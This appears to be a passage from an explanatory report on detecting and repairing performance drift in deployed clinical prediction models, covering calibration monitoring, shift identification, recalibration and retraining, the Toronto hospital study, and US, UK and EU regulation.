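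The detector cannot identify why calibration has changed. If alerts prevent half of the predicted events, the detector will report drift and supply the altered records for updating, which could lead the model to classify those patients as low risk. Any of the corrections for treatment would have to be applied first.

Later methods are designed with more attention to timing and false alarms. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) uses a CUSUM chart to detect whether a model has lost calibration and estimate when. Guan and colleagues describe a method that estimates calibration without any outcomes, using summaries of new patients such as their average predicted risk. Like other outcome-free methods, it cannot detect pure concept drift.

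*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents PITMonitor, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It converts each prediction and its outcome into a single number between 0 and 1 and checks for changes in the distribution of these numbers. An alarm can mean that calibration has improved or worsened, so staff have to inspect the distribution to tell which.

In a test where drift affected only part of the data at first and then expanded, PITMonitor detected the drift in 96.2% of cases, after an average of 1,919 observations. A hospital that learned the outcomes of 50 patients a week would need about 38 weeks to collect that many, plus the wait for the first outcomes.

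Few hospitals have tried such methods. Andersen and colleagues reviewed 39 sources, with searches up to November 2023. Six of the sources described ways to monitor calibration, and only nine reported testing or using any monitoring method in clinical care.

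## Diagnosis, repair and responsibility after an alarm

An alarm shows that something has changed, but the right response depends on the cause. A flu season that doubles the event rate and a faulty analyser that adds false alerts can each raise the share of patients with an alert from 17% to 24%. The hospital should raise its predicted risks during the flu season, but raising them in response to the faulty analyser would cause even more false alerts.

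Staff should check the data feed, identify the type of shift and estimate the harm in each patient group before they choose a repair. If patients may be in danger, staff should restrict or suspend the model before investigating.

### Ruling out a broken data feed

In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) describe a medical institution whose laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. Nobody noticed until a researcher complained that the data made no sense.

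Simple checks can reveal many such faults. Staff can compare a few dozen of the model's inputs with the laboratory's records, count missing values and look for changes in units. For example, a switch from mg/dL to µmol/L would multiply every creatinine reading by about 88.

Faults in images can be harder to see. In *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026) exported the same eye scan in three file formats. The images differed only slightly, but a network outlined the retina correctly in one, left gaps in the outline in another, and missed a different structure in the third.

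The review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that drift tests often cannot distinguish misread data from a seasonal change. It describes a method by Leest and colleagues that maps how the environment, the model and its supporting software affect one another, then uses Shapley values to divide a change among the possible causes. A cause's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, taken over every order in which the causes could be added.

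If a new patient mix alone would raise the alert rate by 2 percentage points, an analyser fault alone would raise it by 4, and both together would raise it by 7, the contribution of each depends on the order in which they are added. The patient mix adds 2 points if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 2.5 points. The analyser's share, calculated the same way, is 4.5 points. The calculation can't assign any of the increase to a cause that is missing from the causal map.

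If the data feed is broken, the hospital should fix it and recalculate the affected predictions. Retraining would adapt the model to faulty data, and the model could fail again once someone repaired the feed.

### Identifying the type of shift

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, developed a method that distinguishes prevalence shift, covariate shift and a mixture of the two without outcome labels. It combines black-box shift detection, which compares the model's outputs, with a maximum mean discrepancy test on a representation from a separate network. That network learned from images without diagnoses, so its representation is not limited to signs of one disease. If either test finds a change, the method continues as follows:

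1. It estimates the new frequency of the disease from the model's outputs.
2. It resamples the reference images to match that frequency. If the estimate has risen from 10% to 20%, it draws a reference set in which 20% of patients have the disease.
3. It compares the representations again. If they no longer differ, it reports a prevalence shift.
4. If they still differ, there is a covariate shift. The method then compares the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling but match after it, the method reports a mixed shift, and otherwise a covariate shift alone.

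The researchers simulated shifts in chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina by changing the mix of patients, scanners or image sources, and repeated each test 200 times.

| Simulated shift | Test images | Average share identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or image source | 500 (1,000 for mammograms) | 89% |
| Prevalence and covariate together | 1,000 | 85% |

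Both tests were needed. With 250 mammography examinations, comparing outputs detected only 25% of scanner changes, while comparing representations detected at least 80% with every trained network. Comparing outputs worked better for prevalence shifts.

The method could still misclassify a shift caused by a new scanner that raises every score. The estimated disease frequency would rise, resampling might make the outputs match, and the method would report a mixed shift even though the disease was no more common. It also has no category for concept drift and cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population. Staff have to determine which of these changed from purchase records, software logs and admission figures.

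### Estimating harm and choosing a response

A covariate shift may be harmless, or it may harm only a few patients. Once outcomes are available for a sample of patients, the hospital can compare the model's performance in each group before and after the shift. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents statistical tests to look for groups in which performance has fallen by more than a chosen tolerance, and then for variables that explain the fall. The tests' guarantee on false discoveries holds for large samples, so a small hospital should confirm any decline it finds with data from later patients.

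The hospital can then choose the smallest repair that fits the cause:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Broken data feed | Fix the feed and recalculate predictions |
| Prevalence shift | Recalibrate the predicted risks |
| New scanner, patients still ranked well | Align the outputs for that scanner |
| Patients ranked worse than before | Fine-tune or retrain the model |
| Serious harm in one group | Restrict use in that group until a repair works |
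| Serious harm, cause unknown | Suspend the model |

Suppose sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 69% in dialysis patients but has hardly changed in others. The hospital could switch the score off for dialysis patients, ask a doctor to review them every day, and keep the score for everyone else. Suspending it everywhere would have a drawback, because it still catches most of the other patients who deteriorate. To judge how serious that drawback is, the hospital needs to know how many of those patients the staff would catch without the score.

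### Recalibration and output alignment

Recalibration changes the predicted risks but not how the model ranks patients. During flu season, the hospital multiplies every patient's odds by 2.25, which adds 0.81 to the log odds. If the alert threshold stays at 20%, every patient whose original prediction was at least 10% now triggers an alert, so the hospital has to check that staff can answer the extra alerts.

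A new scanner needs a different correction, because it can shift the scores without any change in the patients. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, correct this by matching the new scores to the old distribution. Their method, unsupervised prediction alignment, has three steps:

1. Calculate the cumulative distribution of scores on the old scanner and on the new one.
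2. Fit a function, made of straight segments, that converts each new score to the old score at the same percentile.
3. Apply the function to every later image from the new scanner.

Quantile matching adjusts a model's scores after a scanner change without using patients' diagnoses. If 90% of scores are below 0.30 on the new scanner and 90% were below 0.50 on the old one, a new score of 0.30 becomes 0.50.

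The researchers, some of whom worked for the breast-screening company Kheiron Medical Technologies, trained a network to detect breast cancer. They set its threshold using images from one manufacturer's scanner so that sensitivity equalled specificity, then tested it on images from three others. They repeated the experiment with microscope images from hospitals that stain tissue differently. The table gives Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

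| New source of images | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography scanner B | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Mammography scanner C | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| Mammography scanner D | 0.644 | 0.640 |
| Pathology site 4 | 0.868 | 0.864 |
| Pathology site 5 | 0.859 | 0.863 |

The index improved substantially only on scanner B. On the other scanners, alignment mostly traded sensitivity against specificity, bringing the two back towards the intended balance. This still matters because a screening programme chooses that balance deliberately. In one example, the average calibration error was 0.13 on the original scanner and 0.29 on a new one, falling to 0.14 after alignment.

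As few as 250 new examinations gave good results, but the researchers recommend about 500, which many screening sites collect within days. Each scanner gets its own function, so a software update on one machine does not affect the others.

Alignment assumes that the disease is about as common as before and that the model still ranks patients well. If the hospital aligned the deterioration score during the flu season, the alert rate would fall from 24% back to 17%. That would remove 70 of every 240 alerts, some of them correct, just as more patients were deteriorating. Alignment also cannot improve a poor AUROC, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

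### The Toronto study

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) traces the process from alarm to repair in past records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. A neural network used 91 inputs, including laboratory results, transfusions and imaging reports, to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

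The researchers chose a detector by comparing several tests on data they had altered by adding noise or swapping variables. The best combination applied maximum mean discrepancy to the model's outputs. The researchers compared whole groups of patients and also ran the detector every day on the latest 14 days of data, a period slightly longer than the average hospital stay.

| Change | Did the detector find a shift? |
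|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | Yes, and larger in younger groups |
| Patients from nursing homes or other acute hospitals | Yes |
| Sex | No |
| Academic model used in community hospitals | No |
| Community model used in academic hospitals | Yes |
| Changed numbers of BNP and D-dimer tests at one hospital | Yes |
| Upgrade to a more sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No |
| COVID-19, whole period | No |
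| COVID-19, 14-day windows | Yes, in April 2020 |

BNP is a blood marker of heart failure, D-dimer of clots and troponin of heart muscle damage. The detector missed the troponin upgrade, but it examined only the model's outputs, so the new test may still have been harmful. The first wave of the pandemic was probably too short to stand out in the comparison of whole periods.

Models transferred well from academic to community hospitals but not in the other direction. When a model trained at community hospitals moved to academic hospitals, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. Community hospitals admitted more patients from nursing homes, which may be part of the reason. The academic hospitals also had 2.35 times as many admissions, so their larger training set could explain some of the difference.

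Performance fell much more in some diagnostic groups. After the change in BNP testing, AUROC fell by 0.26 for nervous system diseases and 0.23 for mental and neurodevelopmental disorders. After the change in D-dimer testing, it fell by 0.16 for digestive diseases and 0.11 for cancers. These losses would justify restricting the model in the affected groups even if its overall performance were acceptable.

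Training on data from all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Community hospitals gained slightly more, 0.05, from a model trained only on community hospital data. Adding more community data during fine-tuning consistently made the model worse for academic hospitals. At one hospital, the best model was trained without another hospital's records.

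The researchers then simulated updates from March 2019 to August 2020. Updating after a drift alarm worked better than updating on a fixed schedule. The best settings were:

- 1,000 admissions in each drift test, with an alarm at p < 0.01
- updates 120 days apart
- training on all patients from the previous 60 days, a period chosen to allow for delays in recording outcomes

The paper reports that drift-triggered updating raised the AUROC during the pandemic by 0.44 compared with a model that was never updated (p = 0.007). This figure is hard to believe because an AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, close to chance. Yet the original model scored 0.75 to 0.87 in the diagnostic groups the paper describes, and the detector found no shift over the pandemic as a whole. The researchers also appear to have chosen the update settings in the same period in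 which they measured the gain. The study supports updating after an alarm, but a hospital should not expect an improvement of that size.

### How a repair can do harm

A short training window follows recent changes closely but contains few patients. If 1,000 people pass through the imaginary hospital's wards in 60 days, about 100 deteriorate, and perhaps ten of those are on dialysis. A network retrained on so few cases could easily learn a pattern that arose by chance. In the Toronto study, training for longer on the recent data made performance worse, through overfitting and catastrophic forgetting.

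Retraining a network on new cases can make it less accurate on old ones, because training alters the same weights the network uses for both. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Ong and colleagues faced this risk with a network that outlines blood vessels behind the retina. It had learned from healthy eyes and made large errors in eyes with macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. Retraining on diseased eyes corrected the errors in the example they show, but a clinic needs the network to keep working on healthy eyes too. Developers can reduce the risk by mixing older cases into the new training data.

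In another example, a network failed on scans from an older device. Instead of asking experts to label the new scans, the researchers had the original network label them, then trained a second network on distorted copies. The second network was accurate in the published example. This method saves labour, but the second network can learn the original's mistakes, so experts still need to label a separate test set.

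An update can also make a model better for most patients but worse for a few. Suppose it raises sensitivity from 80% to 83% in nine tenths of deteriorating patients and lowers it from 80% to 65% in the rest. Overall sensitivity rises to 81.2%, so a hospital that checked only the overall figure would approve the update.

To catch such losses, the hospital should run the old and new versions on the same patients, including types of patient who were rare in the recent data, and compare the results group by group. It should then run the new version silently for a while and keep the old one ready. If the model's own alerts have changed patients' outcomes, the training data need correction before retraining.

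### Automatic updates

The main argument for automatic updating is speed. Output alignment can correct a new scanner's scores within days, long before biopsies and follow-up reveal how many cancers the model has missed. Automatic updates also depend less on busy staff. Ong and colleagues cite a study in which continual updating did better than occasional fine-tuning, and both did better than leaving the model unchanged.

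The main argument against automatic updating is that the system may act before anyone knows what caused the alarm. It could adapt to a broken data feed, or treat a real rise in disease as a scanner fault. Updates can also make each hospital's copy different, so a trial at one hospital becomes weaker evidence about the others. Subasri and colleagues add that regulations do not clearly define which parts of a continually learning system may change after authorisation.

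Automation is easiest to defend for small, reversible changes such as output alignment. Even for these, Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause is unclear, and suggest waiting a few days so that people can check for other explanations. Retraining can change how the model ranks patients within any group, so a person should approve each new version.

### Rules in the United States

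In the US, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025), in *FDA Oversight*, explain that the agency built its framework for devices that do not change. A manufacturer can now ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan has three parts:

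- a description of the intended changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission if it follows the protocol. For instance, a plan might allow output alignment for new scanners if sensitivity stays within a stated limit. The plan would not cover a hospital that retrained a commercial device itself.

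The FDA is still working out how to measure performance after deployment. According to its summary of a November 2024 advisory committee meeting, one participant asked whether a device that fails at some sites but works at others should face a full recall. A speaker suggested giving duties to the "deployer", the organisation that uses the device.

In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on performance measures, monitoring tools, data sources and the events that should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The American Hospital Association replied in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) by asking for monitoring standards for vendors and developers. A vendor can compare many hospitals and repair the model, but only the hospital knows when it has changed an analyser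 or an admission policy.

The FDA also issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *FDA Seeks Input on GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Regulation*). The paper asks for feedback and creates no new duties. AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The FDA has also hired ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in use. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described the contract on 18 November 2026 but gave no value, timetable or hospital names, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI (2026) formally announced the award on 3 December.

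Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that an advisory group of hospitals will supply 12 months of data for public dashboards and evaluation reports. Recruitment runs until March 2027. If the 12 months start after recruitment ends, full results cannot arrive before spring 2028.

ECRI investigates individual incidents that hospitals and clinicians report to its problem-reporting network, which now covers AI. These reports can reveal a new kind of failure, but not how often it occurs, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported or how often staff used the device without trouble.

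### Rules in the UK and the European Union

In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to plan how they will monitor devices on the market and to report serious incidents. The 2026 report by the UK regulator's expert group addresses when drift amounts to a significant change, which these general duties leave open. The group's views are advice to the regulator and do not bind hospitals.

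The EU's Medical Device Regulation also requires manufacturers to collect data on devices in use, correct problems and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes many AI medical devices. Manufacturers must have a monitoring plan. Hospitals must monitor the system's operation and assign trained people to oversee it. If hospitals have reason to think the system poses a risk, they must suspend it and inform the manufacturer. Like the FDA, the act lets manufacturers specify changes in advance, so that those changes do not require a new assessment.

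The act originally set August 2027 as the date for these duties to apply to AI in medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

### What evidence comes with a device

An alarm is easier to investigate if the hospital knows how well the device originally worked, and for which patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices that the FDA cleared up to 2023. Only 31 (4.5%) had published demographic information on study participants, 60 (8.7%) had an assessment of bias, and six had a randomised trial.

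Evidence of benefit to patients is even rarer. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials and publications on every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, and only three (0.2%) to a study of outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. The search could have missed studies that did not name the device, but such evidence would still be rare unless it missed a great many. By December 2026 the number of authorised devices had passed 1,600, according to Yesil.

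For most devices, a hospital can't look up the performance it should expect in its own patients. It has to measure a baseline when it installs the device, or it will have nothing to compare current performance with after an alarm.

### Who acts in the hospital

Owens and colleagues found that often nobody is responsible for this work. They interviewed ten clinical informatics specialists, three computer scientists, three clinicians and five experts in law or ethics. Nearly all knew that models deteriorate, and many could describe a failure, but hospitals had usually discovered these by chance. One chief medical informatics officer said that the hospital had monitored nothing five years earlier and had begun with a yearly check.

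Each profession had reasons to leave the job of checking a model in use to another. A machine learning researcher thought it was outside a researcher's role. Others described IT departments as too busy keeping old systems running. Clinicians see the patients, but when a failure affects a small group, a nurse may see only one case, and a colleague may see the next one months later.

Owens and colleagues also argue that an institution can benefit from ignorance, because it may escape liability for harm it never knew about. This is their interpretation, and the interviews can't show how often hospitals act on this motive. The sample was small and was recruited partly through personal contacts. Most participants were also academics, so hospitals without a research department may do even less monitoring.

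One participant suggested copying how US hospital laboratories assign responsibility. Each certified laboratory must have a named director, who is responsible for local checks even on tests that the FDA has approved. The director can delegate the work but remains the single point of contact. An equivalent director for AI would receive alarms from every model and have the authority to act on them.

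Schabacker advised hospitals to settle that authority before they introduce a device. Health Data Management lists three decisions that someone must be responsible for: overriding the device immediately, suspending it across a unit, and judging that it is safe to restart. For the deterioration score, any nurse or doctor might override an alert, the AI director might suspend the score on all wards, and a group that includes ward staff might approve its return. The night shift also needs to know whom to call and how to monitor patients while the score is off.
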